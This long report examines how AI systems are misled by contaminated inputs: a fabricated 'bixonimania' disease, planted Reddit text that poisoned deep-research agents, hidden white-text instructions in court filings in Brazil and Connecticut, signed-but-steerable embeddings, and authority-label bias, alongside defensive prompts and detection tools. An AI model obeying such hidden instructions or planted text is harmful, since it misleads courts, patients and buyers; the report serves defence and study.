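The journal *Cureus* withdrew the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree. It doesn't say how the reference to the fictitious disease got into the article. The authors might have copied it from an AI answer, or found the preprint through an ordinary search and cited it without reading it properly.

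Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, since a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, given how strongly models in the medical experiments followed official-sounding sources, but she doesn't report a before-and-after comparison. The preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), has three invented authors and stayed up even longer than the article. According to the server's notice, it went online on 6 May 2024 and the server withdrew it as fabricated on 10 April 2026.

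### Forum posts in research reports

The bixonimania team created new pages. An easier method is to add a comment to a page that AI systems already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this risk at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent turns one question into many web searches and writes a long report with citations. The searches for a given topic kept returning the same few pages, so running many searches may not protect against one bad page.

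The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to five systems. Three of them, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, were open academic research systems whose searches the researchers could record. Pages the public can write on, such as Reddit threads, YouTube pages, Facebook posts and Wikipedia articles, made up 17% to 23% of the results. More than half of those pages came from Reddit. One YouTube video appeared in OmniThink's results for all 11 questions comparing two products.

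The other two systems were commercial products, and for these the researchers could see only the citations.

| System | Pages cited | Written by the public | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 5,157 | 623 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 748 | 3 | 0.4% |

The gap is large enough to matter to a buyer, because a planted Reddit comment would have far more opportunities to reach a report from Gemini than one from OpenAI's system, though both companies describe their products in similar terms. OpenAI's system might still read such pages without citing them, so 0.4% is a minimum.

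To measure the effect without publishing false information, the researchers intercepted search results before they reached the three open systems. When a chosen page came up, they added a sentence of about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. Reddit blocks simple page downloads, so these systems normally receive only a search snippet of about 25 words from a Reddit page. The added sentence was about half as long as that genuine text. In one run, a report on Mexican food in Austin recommended a restaurant that didn't exist and cited Reddit as the source.

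| System | Altered page came up | Report named the invented product, when the page came up | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% is in the middle column. The last column is closer to what a user would face because it also counts the runs in which the search missed the page. With a longer passage of about 130 words at the end of a whole Reddit thread, the rates over all runs were 18% to 31%, although the passage made up at most 4% of the text the systems retrieved.

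The simulation favors the attacker by guaranteeing that the added words appear in the snippet. A real search engine might show a different part of the page, and moderators might delete the comment before the search engine indexes it. The study tested neither possibility, and all three systems used GPT-4o-mini, which is well behind current models.

The effect varied greatly by topic. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports for which the altered page came up, compared with 0% to 30% for a cryptocurrency investment. The altered page never came up for weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate those results. None of the 11 topics was legal, so the study provides little evidence about legal research, and its evidence about finance is weak.

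After an early draft of Zhang and colleagues' study became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that people were already planting comments to influence AI answers, and they changed their rules. These reports are the study's only observations of real attempts, and they led the team to run 460 questions adapted from supplement forums through Co-STORM. The altered text came up in 99 runs, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) recommended a compound that didn't exist. Someone asking about a supplement that medical authorities haven't assessed has few better sources to compare the report with.

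### Outdated and duplicated documents inside organisations

A public post can mislead an AI system even if nobody intended it to. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. Zhang and colleagues trace the advice to a Reddit joke that was then 11 years old. Reddit readers understood the joke, but it became bad advice when the software repeated it without the surrounding conversation.

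The same thing can happen with a company's own documents, but there is much less public evidence of it. Outsiders can scan websites and emails for suspicious links, but they can't scan a bank's shared drive, and an old policy contains no suspicious words. When an employee gets a wrong answer based on an old policy, the company has little reason to publish the error.

Law has the best measurements because statutes are dated, so the Thai study of court decisions could check how often the cited provisions had since changed. Old memos in a law firm's archive probably also cite outdated provisions. Notes that hospital staff copy forward carry a comparable risk, although the experiments on it used errors that researchers inserted.

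As with the StatPearls prototype, a local copy can keep an error after the source is corrected. A dermatology clinic that downloaded the bixonimania article for its assistant in 2025 would still have the sentence describing the disease as emerging, unless someone had checked the collection against retraction notices.

When a system stores several copies of an outdated document, it may miss the current version or retrieve it alongside more copies of the old one. In a hypothetical example, an insurer has one current version of its claims policy and six old copies in project folders. The old copies differ from the current version only in the payment limit. All seven match a question about the limit almost equally well, so if the system picks three at random, the chance that it includes the current version is 3 in 7, or about 43%. Even if it does, the other two passages give the old limit. The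 earlier experiments on repeated reports suggest that some models would count those two copies as independent support.

Companies that sell search or document-management software have a commercial reason to describe this problem as widespread. Surveys that ask managers to estimate how many of their files are out of date may be accurate, but they can't show how often an assistant retrieved one or whether the resulting answer was wrong. An organisation could measure this itself by having the assistant answer 200 real staff questions twice, once from the full collection and once from a copy without superseded documents, and having an expert review the answers that differ.

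### From an attempt to a changed decision

Field evidence often shows who is responsible for contamination, because promotional text has to name what it promotes. Microsoft could connect each button to a company, and a judge who finds hidden text in a court filing can usually see who signed it. Field evidence shows much less about the damage, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose 1,000 people click buttons like those in Microsoft's study. The two sets of percentages below are invented, but neither is absurd.

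| Stage | Cautious guess | Pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Assistant saves the note | 5%, leaving 50 | 80%, leaving 800 |
| Person later asks a relevant question | 20%, leaving 10 | 60%, leaving 480 |
| Note changes the recommendation | 10%, leaving 1 | 40%, leaving 192 |
| Person acts on the changed recommendation | 20%, leaving 0.2 | 50%, leaving 96 |

The results differ by a factor of 480, and Microsoft's published figures don't narrow the range for any row. The Cornell experiments estimate something close to the fourth row, but for older systems and search results on other topics. In the bixonimania case, answers changed, but no patient is known to have acted on one.

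Providers could fill in several of the missing figures, since they hold the saved notes and the later conversations. They could do a paired run on real use by finding notes that came from these buttons and repeating the users' later questions without them. Users would have to agree, because the conversations may include medical and financial details. The last row would still be difficult to fill in, because an AI company's records end with the conversation, and a chief financial officer who chose the recommended supplier might have chosen it anyway.

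## Court cases over hidden instructions in filings

Court rulings on hidden text give unusually full accounts of what people wanted from the AI systems they tried to contaminate, because a judge can order them to explain. In November 2025, Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal court judge, asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether court software might take in one document while the judge read another. Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary. Within nine months, judges in Brazil and the United States had punished people in at least three cases, all involving white text on a white page.

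### Parauapebas, May 2026

In the first case, a worker in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, claimed R$842,500.87 in severance pay, overtime and hazard pay. His lawyers had hidden an instruction in the petition for any AI to answer the claim superficially and not challenge its documents.

Brazil's labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu to help manage cases. According to a *Nota Técnica* (2026) from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, Galileu detected the hidden text, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. The ruling is less specific about how the text was found. In the extract translated in Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the court found the text while processing the petition through the system, then changed the font colour to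 read it. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, credits the court with noticing irregularities in the document. Sagin, who chairs a state bar committee on AI, also doubts that most Brazilian court tools filter hidden text, because their public documentation describes human review, activity logs and staff training instead.

The hidden instruction was probably aimed at the employer's AI, though most reports describe it as an attack on the court's. The lawyers used the verb *contestar*, which in Brazilian procedure means to file a defence, and that is the defendant's job. An assistant that followed the instruction would have drafted a weak defence for the employer's lawyer to sign. The employer never filed a defence, so the worker won part of the claim by default and the instruction made no difference.

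On 12 May the court nevertheless fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 (US$16,000), and reported them to the bar. Brazilian law allows up to 20% for an act against the dignity of justice. Sagin explains that the court weighed the seriousness of the conduct and the need to deter others against the lack of actual harm. It held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any software read it.

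Whether the judge could fine the lawyers at all was a harder legal question, because the same article of the Civil Procedure Code normally leaves their discipline to the bar. That rule protects lawyers from judges who dislike how they argue. The court reasoned that only a lawyer can draft a petition, so the client could not be responsible for the hidden line, and that a lawyer who sabotages the justice system is no longer acting as an advocate. An exception that judges create for themselves needs a clear limit. Restricting it to concealed text is reasonable, because no legitimate argument requires text that the other side cannot see.

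### Bahia, July 2026

More cases followed quickly. Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026) records that a São Paulo civil court ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition. Press reports described the petition as a claim against a bank. In June, the Rondônia state bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for the same practice (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, found such petitions among its own cases and began cataloguing them.

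The best-documented Brazilian case comes from the regional labour court for Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região. A motorcycle courier had appealed over unpaid overtime and extra duties. While staff were preparing the judge's draft opinion, the Galileu tool flagged an anomalous command but highlighted only two words. The staff copied the appeal into Microsoft Word and found a full sentence below the lawyer's name, instructing the reader to grant every request. The court's technology department confirmed the finding.

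On 1 July the court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim for litigating in bad faith, plus R$30,000 for an act against the dignity of justice. It also notified the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The reporting judge, Léa Nunes, wanted the courier to share the fines, but two colleagues outvoted her because he had played no part in the deception.

The courier then won his appeal, as the hidden sentence had asked, so the outcome alone can't show that the sentence had no effect. The written reasons are better evidence. The judges rejected the testimony of the company's main witness, a manager who denied that the company paid bonuses, because the company's representative had admitted paying them in cash. The remaining testimony supported the courier's account of his hours. Readers can check this reasoning against the testimony quoted in the ruling.

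The lawyer dated the appeal 6 May, six days before the Parauapebas ruling, so the case does not show whether that fine deterred anyone.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, August 2026

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for a default judgment. He had added instructions in tiny white type for any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse a court clerk's earlier refusal.

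A person found the hidden prompt in a legal filing without any detection software, by noticing the extra white space that the invisible lines left on the page. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With* (404 Media) attributes the discovery to a person working for the court, while *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) credits Judge Walter Spader, who was reading on paper.

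The court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. He then hid more text in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a *SpongeBob SquarePants* clip. These additions contained no instructions to an AI, and he described them as jokes.

Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He still imposed a sanction on 6 August, in what appears to be the first US decision of its kind. According to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the attempt to a concealed falsehood, which remains improper even if its intended target never reads it.

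Spader also likened the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the decision-maker without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid this because the opponent has no chance to reply. Spader reasoned that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible text that everyone could answer, and that his decision to hide it was itself evidence of a bad purpose.

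The analogy to a secret conversation with the judge works well for text aimed at a judge's assistant, except that the other side had the same file and could have found the text by copying it into a plain editor. The analogy fits the Parauapebas line poorly if that line was aimed at the opponent's own software, since nobody was secretly addressing the judge. Spader's broader principle, that a filing depends on the reader seeing what the filer wrote, covers both cases. He objected to concealed text aimed at a tool that any reader might use.

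The existing rules did not directly cover the conduct. Connecticut had a new rule requiring people who use AI to verify what it produces, but Elliott had tampered with what other people's AI might read. Spader therefore relied on the duty to be honest with the court and on the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. He found no US precedent, so he cited the Parauapebas ruling, which he read in a translation by Google's Gemini. He disclosed this and welcomed honest use of AI by people who cannot afford a lawyer.

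Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now file on paper, though his lawsuit can continue. He told 404 Media that faint grey text on paper could still reach an AI system after the court scanned the page. That is possible, but paper filing prevents the method he used, because white text leaves no ink on the page.

### The audit defence

Elliott said that he had been auditing the court. Some of his earlier motions had come back with only the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the hidden text, and if it did, the text would confirm that a machine had processed the document.

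The concern behind this is reasonable, since a one-word order doesn't explain how the court reached its decision. The Brazilian lawyers' institute that recorded the São Paulo case has also proposed studying what courts should disclose about their use of AI. But Elliott's list omits the actual outcome, in which a person found the text. It also omits the most harmful possibility, in which an assistant writes a slanted summary and the judge relies on it without knowing it is slanted.

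His method was also a poor audit. A request for agreement could not have shown whether an AI was involved, because a favourable ruling might have come from a judge who agreed with him. A harmless request to include an unusual word, like the bot traps in some job advertisements, would have been a better test and would not have favoured either side, though it would still have been a concealed message to the court. Spader did not find the explanation credible, particularly since Elliott kept hiding text after the warning.

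### What one chatbot test is worth

404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the matter. ChatGPT ruled against him. When the journalists asked whether the filing contained a hidden instruction, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it.

This shows that a current chatbot can reject the motion with the hidden text present. The text may still have affected the response, but the journalists reported no run on a clean copy for comparison. The motion was weak because it sought something the clerk had already refused, so ChatGPT might have rejected it more firmly without the hidden text. The chatbot's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. It also mentioned the instruction only when asked, and a court clerk who didn't know about the text would have had no reason to ask.

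A single failed attempt is also weak evidence of how often attempts fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failure is compatible with any true success rate up to 95%. If 30 separate runs had all failed, the upper limit would be about 10%, and it would apply only to the one document and product tested.

Other legal tools have fared worse against hidden text. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a December 2025 test of Vincent, an AI assistant from the legal research company vLex. Researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document, and when they asked Vincent about it, a fake login screen appeared over the chat. Anything a lawyer typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. According to the article, the Connecticut attempt failed because no AI was reading the filings, and the Brazilian attempt failed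 because the court had a tool that screened them.

### What Brazil's courts told judges to do

Brazilian court bodies issued several technical notes on the problem in 2026. The intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts published its note on 5 May, a week before the Parauapebas ruling. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) lists places where judges might find hidden instructions, including:

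- text that is tiny, transparent or the same colour as the page
- invisible characters and text written backwards
- file properties and comments in a web page's code
- image captions, references and the ends of long documents

The centre separates negligence, such as citing a case that an AI invented, from deliberate manipulation, for which it names several possible penalties. The maximum amounts in this table come from Sagin's summary of the law.

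| Legal basis | Conduct | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Procedure Code, articles 80 and 81 | Litigating in bad faith | Up to 10% of the claim, plus the other side's losses and legal fees |
| Civil Procedure Code, article 77 | Act against the dignity of justice | Up to 20% of the claim |
| Penal Code, article 347 | Procedural fraud | Three months to two years in detention, and a fine |
| Professional rules | Breach of a lawyer's duties | The bar decides |

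The criminal charge is the least certain of these. Article 347 punishes someone who alters a place, thing or person during a case in order to mislead a judge or an expert. Text meant only for an opponent's software would be hard to fit into that wording.

The centre suggests that a judge ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden instruction before imposing the article 77 fine, because the law requires a prior warning. This gives an innocent person a chance to explain, since text can be invisible for ordinary reasons, such as words left under a black redaction bar or scanning errors.

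The note also includes a defensive prompt for judges to give their own AI before it reads a case. The prompt sensibly tells the AI to ignore commands in the documents and report any it finds. But it also tells the AI to draft a section condemning the party, with the maximum fine and referrals to the bar and prosecutors. This conflicts with the centre's own advice to ask first and its rule that judges must never let AI weigh evidence or decide a case. It also targets the party, whereas the Parauapebas and Bahia courts fined only the lawyers. A judge who used the prompt as written could receive a draft punishment before anyone had heard an explanation.

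In July the courts of Acre adopted the Minas Gerais recommendations along with a longer defensive prompt from a federal regional court. CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) describes the longer prompt's 11 rules. They include treating all case material as data, withholding the draft until the user confirms if the AI finds a serious warning sign, and asking the user when the request and the documents seem to conflict. Judges can use these prompts immediately and at little cost. However, a model reads them in the same context as the filing, so they give no firm boundary, and neither note reports a test of how well they work.

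The national guidance, CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), recommends that courts treat every filing as untrusted data and separate visible text from suspicious text before an AI reads it. It also recommends that staff keep the suspicious text as evidence and record the discovery in the case file, noting the document, the type of concealment, what the AI system did and which model version it used. The council leaves any penalty to the judge.

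The council also acknowledges that checking the AI's output has limits. Software can block an answer that contains a password, or a supposed summary that announces a ruling, but it can't reliably spot a summary that looks impartial while omitting one side's best argument. The council warns that human review can become a formality when a court handles many cases, unless reviewers can trace each statement to its source. These are recommendations for gradual adoption, starting with the systems most exposed to outside documents, so not every court necessarily follows them. By August, the STJ was already using its AI hardware to look for hidden instructions, according to the minutes of a committee meeting, *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026).

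### Which attempts reach a judge

The known cases are a poor guide to how often people tamper with filings, because they include only the tampering that somebody discovered. Brazil may be prominent among them partly because it uses Galileu and because the STJ's own files were searched. A rise in reported cases after May 2026 could likewise mean that courts had started looking.

The cases are also a poor guide to how often tampering works. In each of the three main cases, the court found the text and said it had no influence on the ruling. If a hidden instruction had removed an awkward argument from a summary, the judge would have seen a normal summary and had no reason to inspect the file. Failures are therefore likely to be overrepresented among discovered attempts.

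Hidden text is also easier to catch than a false document that looks ordinary. It leaves odd gaps on the page, appears when someone copies the text, and has no innocent purpose when it gives orders to an AI. A forged invoice or a misleading description of a precedent has none of these signs. As an invented example, suppose 100 filings contain hidden instructions and 1,000 contain a plausible false document. If courts discover 30% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will find 30 cases of hidden instructions and 20 false documents, so hidden instructions will make up 60% of known cases but only 9% of attempts. Any large difference in detection rates in this direction would make hidden instructions seem a larger share of attempts than they are.

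There is no overall count of hidden text in court filings, but there is one for résumés. *AI Prompt Injections*, an article for employers by the law firm Mintz, cites a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden material meant to influence AI screening. More than 90% of those hid false information, such as invented skills or work history, rather than instructions, so fewer than about one résumé in 1,000 contained hidden instructions. Job applicants and litigants have different incentives, so these rates may not apply to court filings. But the published court cases concern hidden instructions, and hidden false facts may be going unnoticed.

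A court system could make a similar count. According to Sagin, Brazil's national repository held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023. Searching it for phrases addressed to an AI would find many hidden instructions but not hidden false statements, because plain text does not preserve font colour or size, so a concealed sentence looks like any other. To find hidden false statements, a court would need to compare the original pages with the extracted text, though neither check would catch a false statement in ordinary black type.

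## What checking provenance can and cannot do

Checking a document's origin may help to expose a false statement that looks ordinary on the page, but it means answering several separate questions:

- Has the text changed?
- Who issued it?
- Was that issuer entitled to issue it, and is this version in force?
- Is it true?

Cryptography can show whether a file has changed and whose key signed it. Checking whether the issuer had the authority to issue it requires lists and dates that people have to maintain. No provenance check can establish that a document is true, so a hospital that treats a valid signature as a sign of truth may trust some false documents more than it did before it checked signatures.

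### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. If a hospital stores the fingerprint of a kidney society's guideline when it downloads the file, it can recompute the fingerprint a year later, and any difference shows that the file has changed. Changing a drug's starting dose from 5 mg to 50 mg a day, for example, gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same fingerprint.

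A hash doesn't show who wrote the file. Someone who breaks into the society's website can replace both the guideline and the hash printed beside it. A digital signature lets the hospital detect this. The society creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its software signs the guideline by combining the file's hash with the private key. The hospital's software then hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if even one character has changed or if somebody signed with a different key.

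A valid signature therefore proves that someone holding the society's private key signed exactly this file. The hospital still has to know that the public key belongs to the society, usually through a certificate from a trusted third party. It also has to assume that nobody has stolen the private key.

### Approved sources and version dates

Anyone can create a pair of signing keys, so a supplement seller's leaflet can carry a valid signature. An approved-source list addresses this by recording which sources to trust on which subjects. A hospital's list might include a kidney society for kidney dosing but not for cancer drugs, and a bank's list might accept a credit policy from the risk committee but not from a branch manager.

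The list also needs dates, because even an entitled issuer replaces its own documents. Each entry should give the edition, the day it took effect and the day it lapsed. The newest version isn't always the right one. A bank reviewing a loan it refused in 2024 needs the 2024 policy, just as answering the Thai and German court questions required the statute in force at the time.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis, tested an approved list on the UK's official building guidance. The software stored a hash for every official document and kept passages from unlisted documents out of the context. The test ran 72 questions with planted false values, such as a wrong stair width, three times each. With the list, the share of answers that gave the planted value instead of the right one fell from 15.7% to 2.3%,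 and the share of correct answers rose from 42% to 86%.

Unlike a content filter, the list did not judge what a passage said, so it would have admitted a false official document and excluded a true unofficial one. Accuracy on questions without planted text did not fall measurably, but every genuine document in that test was on the list, so there was little reason to expect a drop. A variant that used a different route through the index for one of its checks lowered accuracy on those questions by 32 points.

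Some documents pass all these checks and are still false. The *Cureus* article that presented bixonimania as an emerging condition was the journal's own unaltered text, and it went unretracted for sixteen months. The New Jersey opinion with invented quotations came from a federal judge. Both documents could have carried valid signatures.

### Following a guideline from publisher to answer

Suppose the hospital verifies the kidney society's signature before it indexes the guideline. The table shows what happens to the record after that.

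| Stage | What happens | How the record breaks | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Software checks the signed PDF | It is still intact | Signer, edition, dates, file hash |
| Text extraction | Software copies out the plain text | The signature covers the PDF and not the new text | Text hash, software version |
| Splitting | Software cuts the text into chunks | A chunk has no signature, and its exceptions may be in the next chunk | File hash, position, chunk hash |
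| Indexing | A model turns each chunk into a list of numbers | The numbers may not match the text | Model and version |
| Summarising | A model writes a shorter version | The society never issued these sentences | Source chunks, model, date |
| Answering | The assistant combines chunks from several documents | The reader sees a citation at most | Every chunk in the context, and the answer |
| Saving | The answer goes into memory or a patient's notes | It now looks like the hospital's own record | Link to the answer and its chunks |

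Keeping these links would let the hospital run something like a product recall. If the society withdrew the guideline, staff could find every chunk, summary and saved note that came from it. Deleting the PDF alone could leave its advice in many patient records.

The two indexing problems in the middle of the table are easy to overlook, and experiments show that both can undo an earlier check.

*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies systems that receive documents together with ready-made lists of numbers used to search them. The publisher signs the whole package, but the signature doesn't show that the numbers describe the text. A dishonest publisher can ship harmless text with numbers that make the wrong passage appear in the search results.

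The receiving computer can recalculate the numbers, but different machines give slightly different results, so the check has to allow some tolerance. The search treats each list of numbers as a direction and picks the passage whose direction is closest to the question's. Suppose the right passage is 40 degrees from the question and its nearest rival is 43. If the check accepts anything within 5 degrees of the recalculated direction, an attacker can move the rival to 38 degrees, and the search will pick it instead. More generally, a question is open to attack when the gap between its two best passages is smaller than the tolerance.

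These gaps are often tiny. Even a tolerance as tight as ordinary rounding error left up to 5.5% of questions open to attack, though mostly where the collection held exact duplicates. A tolerance loose enough to accept results from a compressed version of the same model left 98% to 100% of them open. On a small offline device, the attack cut correct answers from 75% to 39%. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis avoid this by having the receiver replace the publisher's numbers with its own rounded ones. A hospital that calculates its own numbers from the start is exposed only if someone can write to its index.

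The building-regulations test shows that summarising can carry a planted claim past a provenance check. Its system has a language model write short descriptions of things in the documents, such as a staircase, and of how they relate. The descriptions don't record which document they came from, so the approved list could not remove them. Five planted answers got past the list, and the system cited no planted passage in any of them. In two such cases from a later run, the full context contained the planted claim in the descriptions each time.

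A genuine document got through in the same way. The thesis left a 2026 amendment off the list but kept it in the index, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 3 when the amendment was not in the index. Although the answers improved, the result shows that the list did not control everything the model read.

### When the label is part of the text

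Models respond to claimed provenance even when nothing outside the text supports it. In MedMisBench, false claims attributed to an authority succeeded 69.5% of the time.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) measured the effect of the label almost on its own. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a one-sentence note saying that a verified source gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Five open-weight models were also given the same wrong answer in differently worded notes. A hedged suggestion always had the least effect and the verified-source wording the most, so the models were responding to how official the note sounded, not just to its presence.

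The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose wrong answers did not increase. Yet it accepted nearly all the false claims from an authority in MedMisBench. Its recall of trivia may be too reliable for a bare note to change its answers, while a plausible medical rule may be harder for it to reject. Whatever the reason, a buyer should not assume that resistance in one subject carries over to another.

Training a model to stop agreeing with its users may not stop it from agreeing with wrong sources. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra found an internal signal for deference to sources and removed it. Agreement with wrong sources fell by 65 to 80 percentage points, while agreement with wrong users changed far less. Removing the signal for deference to users reduced agreement with wrong users far more than agreement with wrong sources.

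Labels can affect which documents a model cites even when they give no information about accuracy. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, told three older models whether a person or an AI had written each document, then swapped the labels. With Llama 3, 59.9% of citations were correct when the relevant document was labelled as written by a person, compared with 44.8% when the labels on the same documents were swapped.

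A forged label can also make false information look like the latest version. The building-regulations thesis planted notices of invented 2026 amendments, and all 18 answers presented the false value as current. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, attributed it to the 2019 edition, then said the 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The automatic scoring often marked such answers correct because they contained the true figure.

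Asking a model to judge its sources is a poor substitute for checking them. In over a million trials with six models, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models reliably detected fabricated statistics when judging a source on its own but accepted them when combining several sources. In some reasoning traces, the model pointed out the fabrication and then endorsed the source anyway.

The safest place for a provenance check is before the text reaches the model. If software writes "signature valid" beside a passage, that label is just more text to the model, and a forger can type the same words. If software instead removes passages that fail the check, there is no label to forge. When the assistant must read unverified material, such as a patient's own account, software can remove any text that imitates its labels and add a note of who supplied the material. The note is useful, but no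 more secure than any other text used to mark off untrusted material.

### What the information is worth

In the earlier odds example, a model favoured the right answer by 4 to 1 and then read a passage that counted ten to one against it. Provenance can change how much such a passage should count. Suppose a genuine passage of this kind turns up in 10% of collections when the wrong answer is true and in 1% when the right answer is true, and a forger plants one in a further 1% of collections in either case. The passage then appears in 11% of collections when the wrong answer is true and 2% when the right answer is, so it counts 5.5 to 1 against the right answer instead of ten to one.

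| What the assistant knows | Weight against the right answer | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it treats three copies as three reports | 1,000 to 1 | 0.4% |
| The three copies share one genuine origin | 10 to 1 | 29% |
| They share one origin, which may be a forger | 5.5 to 1 | 42% |
| Someone planted the passage | None | 80% |

Recognising that the copies have one origin prevents the jump to near certainty, but it only brings the chance back to 29%, since one genuine passage would still be strong evidence. Only knowing that somebody planted the passage restores the chance to 80%.

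The third row shows a drawback of signatures. A valid signature rules out the forger, which lowers the assistant's figure from 42% to 29%. That is the right response to a publisher with a good record, but if this guideline contains a misprint, the signature has made the assistant more confident in the misprint.

Software would need to identify which passages share an origin, and hashes can do only part of this. Identical copies have the same hash, but changing one word changes the hash, so reworded wire stories need a separate comparison. Where software can identify shared origins, the best models can probably use that information, as the earlier experiment on overlapping reports suggests.

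### Finding the text that produced an answer

Signatures and logs help only if someone set them up beforehand. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts markers added in advance with methods that infer an origin afterwards. Markers give verifiable results but require changes to the system, while inference works on existing systems but yields only probabilities. An organisation without a log might start by asking the assistant which passage it used.

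That is unreliable. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (August 2026), Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran had three models answer questions about documents and name the sentences that supported each answer. They then gave GPT-4o only those sentences and repeated the question. The table shows how often the answer was the same.

| Model that named the sentences | All five sets of questions | Legal contracts | Biomedical research |
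|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 59% | 71% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 53% | 55% | 68% |

Between 26% and 47% of the named passages therefore failed to reproduce the answer, which the paper rounds to "roughly half". All three models are old, and newer ones may do better. When a passage failed, the model may have named relevant sentences but left out a necessary one, such as the sentence identifying a person.

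Lin and colleagues call a passage verifiable provenance if the model gives an equivalent answer from that passage alone. Their tool, BLIP, finds a short one in several steps:

1. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the original answer returns. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a faster search that halves the remaining range each time.
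3. It deletes sentences from what is left, first one, then two, then four. When a deletion changes the answer, it restores those sentences and goes back to deleting one at a time.
4. It stops when removing any single sentence would change the answer.

The search adds about 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost of the original question and takes 4 to 10 seconds. Deleting one sentence at a time from the whole document would have cost more than 100 times as much on research papers. In legal contracts averaging about 10,000 tokens, the final passage was about 280 tokens long. Eight people who used these passages to check answers rated the passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for ordinary search results.

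This method would help with contaminated answers because it tests what the model does and doesn't rely on what the model reports. GPT-5.4 usually did not mention the unsupported assertion that had changed its medical answer. A search like this could lead a doctor to that assertion if removing it changed the model's answer.

This method has three limits. First, it finds support for wrong answers as readily as for right ones, so the cold milk advice would come with a verifiable passage. Second, it looks for the shortest text sufficient to produce the answer, so if there were three planted copies and one would have been enough, the reader may see only one. An extended version returns up to five separate passages for about 1.8 times the cost of the question. Third, a short passage can be a poor explanation. If an answer is the average of the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce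 it, but nobody could check the average from that.

### Tracing answers back to planted passages

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that looks for planted text directly, after the search and before the assistant answers. For each of the five retrieved passages, TRACE calculates which words push the model most strongly towards beginning its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same phrase is among the strongest in at least four passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as the reply. It raises an alert if the same influential words then appear in at least three passages.

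The phrase is often the planted answer, so staff can search for it. At this balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of the poisoned sets of passages on three small open models and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean ones. It also picked out words from the planted answer in 81% of the poisoned sets. A more sensitive setting caught over 90% of the poisoned sets in nearly every test.

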